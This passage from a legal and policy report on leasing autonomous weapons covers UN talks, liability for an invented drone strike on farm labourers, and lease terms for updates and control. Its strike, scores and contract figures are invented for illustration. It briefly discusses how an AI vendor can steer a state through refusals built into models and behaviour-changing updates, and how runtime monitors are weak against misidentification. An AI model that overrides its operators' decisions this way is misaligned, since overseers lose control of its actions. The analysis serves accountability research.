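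The December draft places no duties on companies. It keeps responsibility with "States, parties to armed conflict, and individuals" so that it can't pass to machines. The adopted report appears to take the same approach. None of the states that described it mentioned a duty on companies, and Human Rights Watch says the final text lost its references to design and development, the stages at which companies do most of their work. The law can still apply to an individual engineer, but the engineer's employer appears only indirectly, as something a state ought to regulate.

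### What states and campaigners want

The Red Cross committee accepted the July draft as a basis for negotiation but wanted two additions. One would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or contact, or whose target profile represents people. A leased Phantom robot that chose whom to shoot would be unlawful under that rule, however careful the client was. The other would limit autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, because the committee says other objects change status. An army may use a civilian bus to carry soldiers in the morning and give it back by the afternoon. A client leasing a weapon could also check this limit more easily, since it is easier to test whether a model recognises tanks than whether it can tell when a pickup truck is serving an army.

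The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wants a binding treaty. In March it asked the experts to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations" from the introduction to the measures on testing and review, so that the measures themselves would become obligations (Stop Killer Robots, *Box IV*, 2026). It also welcomed the statement that accountability cannot pass to machines (Stop Killer Robots, *Box V*, 2026).

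In August, a campaign briefing from Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties in favour of negotiations. By the end of the September session, the count was 70 of the 128 parties, a majority, according to Human Rights Watch. Brazil spoke for a group of 47 states, and Algeria for the African parties. Austria, Mexico, Ireland and New Zealand argued that another round of discussion would add little after ten years, and that negotiators could settle the open questions.

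Russia's delegate replied that existing law fully applies to these weapons and that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions. He accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. Israel stressed that the report leaves open whether any rules will be binding. The United States praised the definition and the paragraphs on human judgement, then asked for more expert work and voluntary exchanges about national practice.

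Turkey's position affects leases most directly. Turkey recorded that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument, that references to human control create no new legal standard, and that nothing in the report requires anyone to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets". Turkey exports armed drones, and other vendors' home states probably share its concern. Its statement doesn't stop a client from obtaining the training data by contract, but the client can't claim that the UN text entitles it to them.

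Russia is right that the commander's duties already exist. A client's officer must take feasible precautions with a leased drone as with any other weapon. But a lease adds the question of who has to tell that officer what an update did, and the existing rules are much less helpful on that. Leaving the form of control to each state would not answer the question for a client whose vendor works under another state's law.

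Singapore shares the hope for binding rules, but argued that a treaty without the states that develop and operate these weapons would hardly be effective. This objection applies only partly to leases. If a client joined a treaty and its vendor's home state did not, the client would still have to refuse weapons that broke the rules, and vendors that wanted its business would have to offer ones that complied. But a vendor might instead lease its weapons to a client that had not joined.

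### The Review Conference of November 2026

The question went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on Saturday the 21st. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

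Accounts differ on who was decisive. Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the watered-down result to all three. Under a consensus rule, an objection from any one of them would have been enough.

The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoni, said that states settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts now have until 2028 to develop an instrument. They will also recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol, A News reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that the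 path to a binding instrument was "not closed". Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, warned that delaying a binding instrument puts civilians at risk.

The time the process takes may matter more than the change of verb. States can develop a text and then decide to make it binding, but in two years vendors could update a leased weapon's software dozens of times and sign leases that run well past 2028. A client that signs in 2027 might have to return a weapon or have it altered before its lease ends.

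States could also pursue an instrument through the UN General Assembly, which can act by majority. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in one of the Assembly's committees that calls for negotiations on an instrument. States have gone outside the CCW before, when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia, India, South Korea and South Africa all warned against moving the talks or splitting them between forums, though South Africa also wants a treaty.

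### What binds today

Until states agree on further rules, a leased autonomous weapon falls under the same law as other weapons. All parties to a conflict must distinguish between civilians and military targets, avoid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and take feasible precautions. They may not use weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. These rules apply to the client state whether it owns or rents the weapon. The vendor's home state can add conditions through its export licences.

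The duty to review new weapons binds the more than 170 states that have joined Additional Protocol I, including Germany, Ukraine and Britain. Turkey, Israel and the United States have not joined, and lawyers disagree about whether customary international law imposes the same duty on them. The United States reviews its own weapons as a matter of policy, but it doesn't review weapons for foreign armies that lease them from American companies.

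A client that has joined the protocol has to know what its leased weapon will do before fielding it, but no international rule requires the vendor to provide the test results, the training data or notice of changes. If the vendor refuses, the client's lawyers can test the weapon themselves or advise their government not to use it.

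## Who answers for a mistaken or unlawful strike?

Suppose the client's lawyers neither test a new software version nor advise against it, and a strike then kills civilians. The client state may owe reparation to another state, and prosecutors may investigate the people involved. The victims' families may sue, and the vendor and the client may argue over who pays under the lease. Each kind of responsibility has its own legal test, so a state may have broken the law even if nobody committed a crime, and a vendor may avoid a lawsuit but still owe its client money.

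### A constructed strike

This invented strike uses the drones and the update from the constructed example. On Monday, an engineer in the vendor's home state releases a retrained recognition model with the note "Improved detection of vehicles". On Wednesday, the client's technicians install it without testing it on their own images. On Friday night, a farm lorry carrying irrigation pipes and nine labourers drives down the road that the drones watch. The old model would have scored the lorry at 0.70 for "rocket launcher", below the alert threshold of 0.80, but the new one scores it at 0.83. The operator, a soldier of the client state, sees an alert beside a blurred thermal image. The squadron's commander has told operators to act fast because launchers soon move away. The operator approves the strike in twenty seconds, and all nine labourers die.

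Without the update there would have been no alert. But the operator could have refused, and the commander could have kept the old version until someone had tested the new one.

### The client state and the home state

A state is responsible for a strike if the strike is its own act and breaches one of its international obligations. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out this rule in its *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The articles aren't a treaty, but international courts treat many of them as customary law.

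The strike is the client's act. Under Article 4, the official conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, counts as the state's own. The International Court of Justice called this rule customary in 1999, according to a United Nations collection of rulings on the articles. The vendor's ownership of the drone makes no difference, because the rule concerns who acted. The state would normally be responsible even if an operator disobeyed orders, since Article 7 covers organs that exceed their authority.

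Showing a breach is harder. A mistaken strike on civilians does not violate IHL if the attacker did everything feasible to verify the target. The client's best argument is that its forces relied in good faith on a product that had worked for months. But its technicians could have tested the new version on recorded video of the same road, and nothing in the example forced them to install it that week. A tribunal would have good grounds to find that the client had not taken feasible precautions. The vendor's carelessness would not excuse the client, because the client has its own duty to verify.

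In a contractor-operated service, the vendor's employee might have approved the strike. Under Article 5, the client would answer for the employee if its law had empowered the company to exercise governmental authority, and launching weapons for an air force is a strong example. Under Article 8, it would answer if the employee had acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice applies this strictly, asking whether the state had effective control of the operation in which the violation occurred. An employee who ignored lawful instructions is the hardest case, because Article 7, on acts that contravene instructions, covers companies under Article 5 but not people who merely follow instructions under Article 8. The client also couldn't avoid responsibility by calling a company team "civilian" if the team worked as part of its air force, since the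 commentary on Article 4 rejects denying official status to a body that in truth acts as a state organ.

The engineer's update is probably not the client's act. Writing software at a company is not an exercise of governmental authority, and the client did not ask for a model that raised more false alerts. If the ministry had built the drone itself, the engineer would have been a state official, and the careless testing would have been the state's own conduct. Because it bought the software instead, the client can argue that it did not know about the fault.

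The company's home state licensed the export and the maintenance. It did not launch the strike, and a private company's work is not normally treated as the state's conduct, but Article 16 makes a state responsible for helping another state to commit a wrongful act. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Article 16 Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* summarises the Commission's conditions. The assisting state must know the circumstances and intend its help to facilitate the act, and the act must be one that would also have been wrongful for the assisting state. The help must have contributed significantly to the act, but need not have been essential.

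The text of Article 16 mentions knowledge, the Commission's commentary adds intention, and lawyers disagree about how much difference this makes. They have raised the article over several recent conflicts. Moynihan (2016) cites states that opened their airspace for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and states that allegedly helped with American drone strikes in Yemen and Pakistan. Just Security's *The Law of Aiding and Abetting (Alleged) War Crimes* discusses American and British support for Saudi strikes in Yemen. Milanovic (2021) examines intelligence sharing in military operations, which closely parallels a software update because both identify targets for the recipient.

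The home state would almost certainly not answer for the strike on the lorry, because it knew nothing about the update. If UN investigators reported five similar strikes and the home state then renewed the vendor's maintenance licence, it could no longer claim ignorance. Even then, repeated mistakes would be weaker evidence than a client's known policy of bombing villages. If both states are responsible, neither can use the other's role as an excuse. The International Law Commission (2001) notes that the same conduct may be attributable to several states, each responsible for its own conduct under its own obligations.

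State responsibility can lead to compensation for victims, but slowly and only through governments. After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice. They settled in 1996 for $131.8 million, of which $61.8 million was for the families of the 248 Iranians who died. It would be harder for the labourers' families if they are citizens of the client state, because no foreign government would normally claim for them. They would have to go to the client's own courts or a human-rights court. The Commission's articles do not cover claims against the vendor, because they leave aside the responsibility of private companies.

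### The operator and the commander

The war crime closest to this strike is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, requires intent and knowledge unless the statute provides otherwise. Under this rule, a person must mean to cause a result or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reports that, in the Katanga case, the court declined to extend the rule to people who foresee a risk and accept it.

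The operator believed that the lorry was a rocket launcher and so did not intend to attack civilians. The operator would be in a very different position if the video had shown the labourers clearly. A prosecutor would need the image as it appeared on the operator's screen that night, because a sharper copy made later would make the mistake look more obvious than it was.

The commander may have been negligent in installing an untested version and hurrying the operators, but this does not show a wish to kill civilians. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, command responsibility can apply to commanders who should have known of their forces' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. But it requires a crime by a subordinate. If the operator committed none, the commander is not liable under Article 28, because an attack by the drone itself does not count as a subordinate's crime.

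German prosecutors reached a similar result in a case that involved no autonomous weapon. In September 2009 a German colonel near Kunduz, Afghanistan, called in an air strike on two stolen fuel tankers, and the strike killed dozens of civilians. The prosecutors closed the case in 2010 because they accepted that the colonel had believed only insurgents were present.

The answer may change if the commander knows how often the software is wrong. Suppose the drone attacks on every alert without an operator and can attack twice per mission. Using the invented figures and treating each alert as independent, the chance of hitting at least one civilian object is about 41% per mission under the old version and 76% under the new one. Either risk would make a launch over a busy road very hard to justify, but neither makes a civilian hit nearly certain on a single mission. Over ten missions with the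 new version, a civilian hit is practically certain. A prosecutor could argue that a commander who knew the figure and ordered all ten had the knowledge that Article 30 requires. No court has yet decided whether to count by mission or by campaign. The commander in this case had only the vendor's favorable release note.

Other courts have accepted a lower standard of fault. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for an indiscriminate attack under Additional Protocol I. National military courts can go further and punish soldiers for neglecting their duties. So the commander might well lose a command or face a disciplinary charge, which is the most likely personal consequence in this example.

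### The vendor's engineer

In *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024), the legal scholar Marta Bo turns to engineers, arguing that lawyers have concentrated too much on users. She begins with an Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 while in autonomous mode. American accident investigators found failings by both the safety driver and the company, but prosecutors charged the driver and dropped their inquiry into Uber.

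For the engineer, the first difficulty is causation. Under the usual test, a person caused the harm if it would not have happened but for their conduct, and the lorry's old score of 0.70 suggests that the engineer meets this test. But so would the person who photographed the training lorries. Bo therefore prefers theories based on whether the engineer could understand and foresee the risk, and whether preventing it was part of the engineer's job. Under these theories, a mislabelled training photograph might be the labeller's fault. She also doubts that the programmer is responsible for the screen through which a user supervises a car, and by the same reasoning somebody else would be responsible for a confusing alert screen. The operator's approval does not necessarily break the chain of causation, because the vendor designed the software expecting operators to act on its alerts.

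The engineer's work must also be connected to an armed conflict. This requirement protects someone who finished a model in peacetime, years before a war, but it protects the engineer of a leased weapon much less, because updates continue during the fighting. Bo notes that programmers may have to update a weapon or modify its target parameters before or during an operation, and that the question then becomes what they could foresee about that particular attack. She also reports McFarland and McCormack's view, in *Mind the Gap* (2014), that programmers may control a weapon's specific behaviour as well as its general range of behaviour. This view is more convincing for an engineer who adjusts a threshold for one client's patrols than for one who writes a general library for fifty customers.

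Intent is the hardest requirement to meet. Three versions of the engineer show why.

| What the engineer did | Mental state | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Never tested the model on roads with mostly civilian traffic | Negligence | No war crime |
| Saw the rate of false alerts quadruple and released the model anyway | Recklessness | Possibly a war crime under the Yugoslav tribunal's approach, probably not under the Rome Statute |
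| Added farm lorries to the target profile in order to kill farmers | Intent | A war crime, even though the operator was innocent |

Bo accepts that negligence can't make programmers war criminals. She warns that if courts also exclude recklessness, they will rule out programmers' responsibility in most of the cases people expect. The engineer in the middle row might still face a manslaughter or negligent homicide charge at home, since many countries punish careless killing. But such laws have seldom, if ever, been applied to someone whose software contributed to a foreign army's strike. An engineer might also be liable for staying silent. If the engineer discovered the fault on Thursday, had a legal duty to warn and said nothing, the omission could count as a cause of Friday's deaths.

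A prosecutor might instead accuse the engineer of helping someone else commit a crime. Hathaway, Francis and colleagues (2019), in *Aiding and Abetting in International Criminal Law*, find that courts have long struggled with the right standard. The Rome Statute requires the helper to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, while the Yugoslav tribunal accepted knowledge as enough. Neither standard would make the engineer liable in the lorry case, because the operator and the commander committed no crime that the engineer could have aided. The standard would matter if a client were hunting civilians and the engineer knew this but kept tuning the model. The company can't stand trial at the International Criminal Court, which tries only natural persons.

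### Suing the vendor in American courts

Civil claims require less fault than criminal ones, because carelessness can be enough. Much of the law on suing weapons companies is American, and until 2026 it strongly favoured the companies.

*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash. His father argued that he died because the escape hatch opened outward, as the federal contract required. The Supreme Court created the government contractor defence, which protects a supplier from a design-defect claim if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of the dangers it knew about.

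Some lower courts gave contractors wider protection under a different rule. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government, but not over claims that arise from the military's combatant activities in wartime, and these courts extended that exclusion to contractors. Relatives of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the government and the companies that had worked on the Aegis combat system of the US warship that shot the plane down. In 1992 a federal appeals court rejected both claims. It reasoned that forces in combat owe no duty of reasonable care to the people they attack, even by mistake, and that allowing suits against the makers would create such a duty. In *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), the appeals court in Washington, D.C. stopped Iraqis from suing contractors over abuse at Abu Ghraib prison, because the companies' staff worked within a military operation.

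The U.S. Supreme Court changed the law in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). In 2016, Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative who worked for a Fluor subcontractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, blew himself up on the base, killing five people and wounding 17. One of the wounded was Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted him. The military required its contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible, and it had cleared Nayeb for work despite knowing of his Taliban past. But the army's investigators blamed mainly Fluor. The company had let Nayeb borrow tools he did not need for his job, which he used to make the bomb, and nobody had escorted him off the base, although the rules required it. Hencely sued Fluor under South Carolina law, and the lower courts dismissed his case because it arose from combat.

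On 22 April 2026 the Supreme Court reversed the lower courts by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that federal law blocks such a suit only where the contractor did what the government had ordered or authorised. He relied partly on an example from *Boyle*, in which the government buys an air conditioner and specifies its cooling capacity but not how to build it, and the maker can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that a trial would put the army's own decisions before a jury. Fluor has indicated that it will blame the military, and its lawyers may question commanders and demand sensitive documents. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether Fluor was negligent.

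According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *No Orders, No Preemption* (2026), the Supreme Court's ruling replaces a blanket rule with an inquiry into the particular conduct. It also overrides the tests that the appeals courts in Washington and Philadelphia had used, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026). Congress could restore the wider protection, as it did for contractors in atomic weapons tests.

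For companies that maintain weapons for American forces, liability now depends on what the military instructed. If a mechanic skips a calibration that the manual requires and the drone then hits the wrong building, the company can no longer rely on the combat setting alone as a defence. The company keeps a strong defence if an officer ordered the mechanic to skip it because the drone had to fly within the hour. Most cases will fall between these, such as when the manual requires calibration "as needed", so companies will want orders in writing.

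The software update in the worked strike resembles the air conditioner. Suppose the contract requires the model to detect at least 90% of military vehicles but sets no limit on false alerts. The vendor could have met that figure while keeping false alerts low, so the contract did not require it to release a dangerous version. *Boyle* would probably not protect a standard update that goes to every customer either, because the government did not design it. The vendor would have a stronger defence if officials had seen the false-alert rate and approved the release. The claim could still fail on the reasoning of the Iran Air case, because the labourers were the target of an attack, whereas Hencely was a soldier on his own side's base. The Supreme Court left room for that reasoning where a suit challenges the military's own decision, and a court might treat the operator's approval as such a decision.

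The labourers' families would be suing over a foreign army's strike. The American defences protect decisions of the American government, so a vendor that leases directly to another state probably can't use them. But a judge might send the case to the client's courts or refuse to examine another government's military decisions, and the law of the place where the strike happened might apply. The client state may also be immune in its own courts. In 2016, in a case over the Kunduz strike, Germany's highest civil court held that the country's law on officials' liability did not cover its forces' combat operations abroad. Germany had paid many of the Kunduz victims' families without accepting liability.

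### Who pays under the lease

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. Vendors often want the client to indemnify them for claims arising from the weapon's use, while clients want the vendor to cover losses caused by defects. The lorry case fits both descriptions. The figures below are also invented.

Suppose the client pays the nine families $100,000 each and asks the vendor for the $900,000. The lease requires the software to detect at least 90% of military vehicles. The update raised detection from 80% to 95%, which cured a breach of the lease. The lease sets no limit on false alerts, so the vendor may owe nothing. If it did set one but capped the vendor's liability at $500,000, the client would still pay $400,000.

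If the families instead sue the vendor in its home state and win, the vendor can make the client pay, provided the client has indemnified it for use of the weapon. Courts in many countries refuse to enforce such promises for deliberate wrongdoing, and sometimes for gross negligence. A vendor's indemnity is also worth only what the vendor can pay, which matters for a company like Foundation if it can't pay its staff.

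*Hencely* will probably make these indemnities more expensive. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) expected defence contractors to reconsider their approach to risk and contract pricing. An indemnity moves money between the companies and governments that sign it. It can't transfer a prison sentence or give the client state a defence against another state's claim.

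### The responsibility gap

Nobody in the basic version of this strike has clearly committed a war crime. Some philosophers think autonomous machines make such outcomes unavoidable. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns from experience may behave in ways its maker couldn't predict and its operator can't control, so its harms fall into what he called a responsibility gap.

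Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. He considered blaming the programmer, the commander and the machine. The programmer may have warned the buyer that the system makes mistakes, and neither the programmer nor the commander determines its later choices. Sparrow thought it unfair to hold a commander responsible for decisions that the commander's orders did not settle. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

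Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's human-rights clinic, found significant hurdles in criminal and civil law to holding individuals accountable for the actions of autonomous weapons. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, agrees that such weapons may sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, but she thinks nobody should face criminal punishment in such a case. She proposes that states pay instead, under a law of "war torts" modelled on ordinary civil liability.

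One reply to Sparrow is that commanders already accept responsibility for weapons whose exact effects they can't predict. An artillery officer chooses to fire near a village without controlling exactly where each shell lands. In 2016, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compared weapons to other engineered products, such as bridges, for which a society sets a tolerable failure rate. If the product fails more often than that, those who built or approved it are to blame. This reply works for the lorry, because the update quadrupled a failure rate that somebody could have measured. It is less comforting for the families when the weapon stayed within the tolerable rate.

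Critics also deny that the gap is new. Soldiers rarely go to prison for honest mistakes, which the law does not generally treat as war crimes. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the Pentagon punished no one. Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, pointed to the existing gap for human mistakes in answering critics of autonomous weapons. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to him, accepts that a gap already exists but objects to treating it as inevitable. It adds that the two gaps are hard to compare, because people and machines increasingly work together in the same targeting systems. That objection applies well to the lorry, which neither the soldier nor the software selected alone.

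Sparrow's argument is weaker when a leased weapon's software is frozen than when it keeps learning. With frozen software, the engineer determined the response to the lorry on Monday, even if nobody knew what it would be, and better testing could have revealed it.

A lease mostly spreads existing duties among the parties. The client must still verify its targets, the home state is still responsible for the licences it grants, and the vendor still has whatever duty of care the applicable law imposes. The lease can make the vendor easier to hold legally responsible, because the vendor keeps sending updates and technicians into a war instead of delivering a finished product and leaving.

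But a lease also separates people who would otherwise share what they know. The engineer knew about the new model but not the road, and the commander knew about the road but not the new model. Criminal liability depends on one person having both kinds of knowledge. If the engineer had worked nearby and told the commander about the false alerts, the commander could have become criminally liable by launching anyway. A state that buys a weapon outright but leaves its software to the vendor has the same problem, so outsourcing the knowledge matters more than who owns the weapon.

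### What the claimants would have to prove

Each claim depends on different evidence, and the people with the most to gain from it usually hold the least.

| Claim | What the claimant must show | Evidence | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the client state | Its forces struck and did not take feasible precautions | Drone video, approval log, record of any tests before installation | Client |
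| Against the home state | It knew the circumstances and its support contributed significantly | Licence files, warnings from diplomats and monitors | Home state |
| Against the operator or commander | Intent and knowledge | The screen as it looked, orders, earlier complaints about false alerts | Client |
| Against the engineer | Foresight of the harm and a causal link | Test reports, messages, both versions of the model | Vendor |
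| Civil suit against the vendor | Carelessness that the military had not ordered | Specifications, maintenance records, the client's inquiry | Vendor and client |
| Client's claim under the lease | Breach of a promised standard | The lease, accuracy tests on agreed images | Both |

The most useful test would be to run the drone's recorded video through both the old and new models. If the old model scores the lorry at 0.70 and the new one at 0.83, the update caused the alert. The test needs the client's original recording, since a compressed copy may produce different scores. It also needs the vendor's old model, the threshold that applied that night and the code that prepared the images. Nobody can run the test if the vendor overwrote the old model or the client deleted the video after thirty days. A drone that explodes on its target may also destroy the only copy of its video.

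The client would prefer to find a software fault, and the vendor a careless operator. In *Hencely*, the most important evidence against Fluor was the army's own inquiry, and Fluor didn't dispute that military officials had found it in breach of its contract. But the army had cleared the bomber for work, so it had much to gain from that finding. A client's inquiry into the lorry would deserve caution for the same reason, particularly if the investigators could not examine the model.

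The families would have photographs of the wreck, hospital records and the names of the dead, which could prove that the victims were civilians. To find out whether the operator had a clear view of the victims or the engineer had seen the false-alert rate, the families would need information from a foreign company or an army at war, and either may refuse on grounds of trade secrecy or national security.

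## What should a lease settle about firing?

No international rule entitles a client state to notice of updates, the vendor's test results or copies of old models, so it has to bargain for them before it signs. The lease should let an officer of the client state make every decision that changes what the weapon attacks, and should entitle that officer to the information needed to make it. The vendor should keep a duty to warn and a limited right to withdraw its services, but no power over a weapon already on a mission.

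*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2026) calls the contracting stage a critical opportunity. This stage determines what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who answers for which failures. But a contract can't override the law. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) notes that, for civilian systems, the parties may divide tasks, information and liability between them but can't change a role that the law assigns. In war, a clause stating that the vendor "takes no part in targeting" would not protect the vendor's technician from attack while the technician is launching an armed drone, and would not relieve the state of its duty to verify targets.

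### Ten functions and who decides them

In the last column of the table, "published" marks an allocation that a proposal or procurement rule broadly supports, and "inferred" marks one that rests only on reasoning from known cases and examples.

| Function | Who decides | Who must be consulted | Record | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target profiles | Client's commander | Client's lawyers, vendor's engineers | Active target classes for each version | Published |
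| Confidence thresholds | Client's commander | Client's testers, vendor | Every change, with time, name and reason | Published |
| Update approval | Client's commander | Client's testers and lawyers, vendor | Version number, test results, signed acceptance | Published |
| Remote access | Client, for each session | Vendor | Who connected, when, and what they changed | Inferred |
| Test data for legal review | Client chooses its own test images; vendor must hand over its results | Client's lawyers | Both sets of results | Published |
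| Training | Client sets the standard; vendor teaches | Crews and their instructors | Who trained on which version | Inferred |
| Emergency stop | Client's duty officer | Vendor at the design stage, nobody in the moment | Each use and each practice stop | Inferred |
| Service suspension | Vendor, on the grounds and notice that the lease lists | Client and home state | Written notice with reasons | Partly published |
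| Log custody | Client | Vendor, which gets the extracts it needs to fix faults | Alerts, scores, versions and approvals | Published |
| Incident inquiry | Client opens it; an outside investigator leads it | Vendor, victims' representatives | Original video, old and new models, settings | Inferred |

Goussac and Boulanin want contracts to require the documents that lawyers need for repeated reviews, and want states to publish the error rates and confidence thresholds they will accept. They also think a state must be able to test a supplier's claims itself or through an evaluator it trusts.

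Some of the support comes from outside the weapons field. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which deals with AI in public spaces, proposes that a city's contracts state when the city may pause a system or roll it back, and what updates, audits and retraining will cost. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon's new software instruction requires suppliers of AI coding tools to guarantee that they won't train outside models on government data, and to let officials audit how the tools are used. A client could ask for the same terms to cover its drone footage.

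The parties can also exclude some target profiles. The ICRC (2026) wants a treaty to limit the targeting of people and of objects that are not military by nature, and the parties could write the same limits into a lease now.

Remote access should stay closed until the client state opens it. One of the state's duty officers should hold the emergency stop, because that officer knows what is happening around the weapon and an engineer abroad usually doesn't.

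### Decision sovereignty

Much of the published support for the client's control of versions, limits and logs comes from *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026), written in response to the Anthropic dispute. Wei and Shu define decision sovereignty as a state's ability to keep authority over which outputs may inform which actions, which model handles each task, which version runs, what limits and thresholds apply, what the logs record, and who gives final approval.

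They also describe how a supplier can gain control without being in the chain of command. It can build refusals into the model, change the model's behaviour through an update, threaten to withdraw, or keep the records that would explain a failure. Staff can also gradually get used to one company's product and start to treat its limits as normal.

Wei and Shu propose putting state-owned software between the vendor's model and any action. On a leased drone, the vendor's model might output "rocket launcher, 0.83". The state's software would compare that score with the state's threshold, check the position against a map of protected sites, record the model's version and pass the alert to an operator. If the vendor withdrew, the state would connect another model and keep everything else.

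This arrangement would prevent the vendor's technicians from changing the threshold. A retrained model could still give farm lorries higher scores, so the client would have to test each version.

Wei and Shu describe their argument as conceptual and report no experiment. They also keep the inner workings of their system secret, so nobody could test it from the paper. They would never let a model's output directly trigger an attack, which rules out autonomous weapons. A client that launched a radar-hunting drone could control its version and limits beforehand, but could not approve each strike.

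In February 2026, an American drone, the YFQ-44A, switched in flight between autonomy programs from Anduril and Shield AI and completed the same test points under both, according to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* (2026). This is the nearest thing to a test of replaceable software so far, but the account includes no weapons release. Replacing a targeting model would take longer, because the substitute would need its own tests and legal review. Few small clients would own a common interface like the one that made the switch possible.

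### Compliance by design

Gerald Mako uses "compliance by design" to mean building legal duties into a weapon from the start instead of leaving them to the operator's judgement. Lawyers review the system before it enters service. Engineers turn legal rules into safeguards such as geofences and abort mechanisms, and the developer keeps records so reviewers can see how legal concerns shaped the design.

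Shield AI's Hivemind program has independent monitors that keep the AI within preset limits during a mission. Such a monitor works well for a geofence, since software can calculate whether a drone has crossed a line. It would be a much weaker safeguard against mistaking a lorry for a launcher, because it would have to recognise objects better than the model it was checking.

Developers have tried these safeguards in simulations and test flights. Mako cites no trial comparing mistaken attacks with and without them, and he warns that proprietary algorithms are hard to validate under jamming. ICRC's *Collaboration without over-reliance* (2026) calls the practical meaning of "lawful by design" an open question. It could mean coding legal rules into the AI, reviewing law and risk during design, or holding companies to certain standards. A client can fairly easily write the reviews and standards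 into a lease, but would struggle to specify code that applies the law.

A lease should also cover training, because an exported weapon does not automatically come with the training and oversight that its maker assumed. Rafael's L-Spike loitering missiles, for example, have buyers in 41 countries. One operator can supervise up to four of the missiles, and authorises the final dive after identifying the target on video. According to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design V* (2026), Israeli manufacturers generally leave the legal judgement to the operator in this way and build few independent limits into the weapon. A client that leases one of these systems therefore needs good training terms at least as much as technical safeguards.

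### One update, step by step

This procedure uses the invented update that raised detection from 80% to 95% and quadrupled the false alert rate. The additional figures are also invented.

1. Notice. The vendor sends the new version to the client's test computer, not to the drones, at least 14 days before the planned installation. The notice lists the new training images, the known faults and the expected change in false alerts. "Improved detection of vehicles" would not be enough.
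2. Test on the client's data. The client's testers run both versions on 10,000 objects that their own drones have filmed, 200 of them military. The old version raises 160 genuine alerts and 49 false ones. The new version raises 190 genuine alerts and 196 false ones. The testers then raise the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90. The new version now raises 180 genuine alerts and 49 false ones, which is better than the old version on the first count and equal on the second. They repeat the test on footage they have not used before, since a threshold that suits one set of recordings may suit another badly.
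3. Legal check. The lawyers compare the results with those they relied on in their first review. Pump Court Chambers' *The weapon that changes after you field it*, an article from a set of British barristers, expects reviews to end increasingly with conditions of lawful use instead of a yes or no. Here the condition is that nobody sets the threshold below 0.90. American forces would need a legal check in any case, because Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of an intended modification as well as of a purchase, according to the Modern War Institute.
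4. Commander's acceptance. The commander signs for the version and its threshold together, after the testers have explained what will change. Approvals for patrols that the commander gave under the old version lapse.
5. Staged installation. For a week, two drones run the new version in the background, where it records alerts without showing them to operators. The client expects about 23 alerts per 1,000 objects. If the log shows nearer 39, the drones are probably still using the old threshold, and the installation stops.
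6. Rollback. The client keeps the old version on its own computers and can restore it without the vendor. The old threshold has to come back too, because the old model would miss many launchers at 0.90.

The procedure takes about three weeks if the vendor delivers on time. The farm lorry in the invented strike scored 0.83. Under the new threshold it would have raised no alert, so no operator would have had to decide about it in twenty seconds.

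An update that leaves the test alerts unchanged, such as a correction to the battery display, could go through in a day.

### An urgent fix under attack

Suppose the enemy starts hiding its launchers under canvas and the drones stop finding them. Rockets hit a town every night. The vendor has a fix ready this evening, and three weeks is too long to wait to use it.

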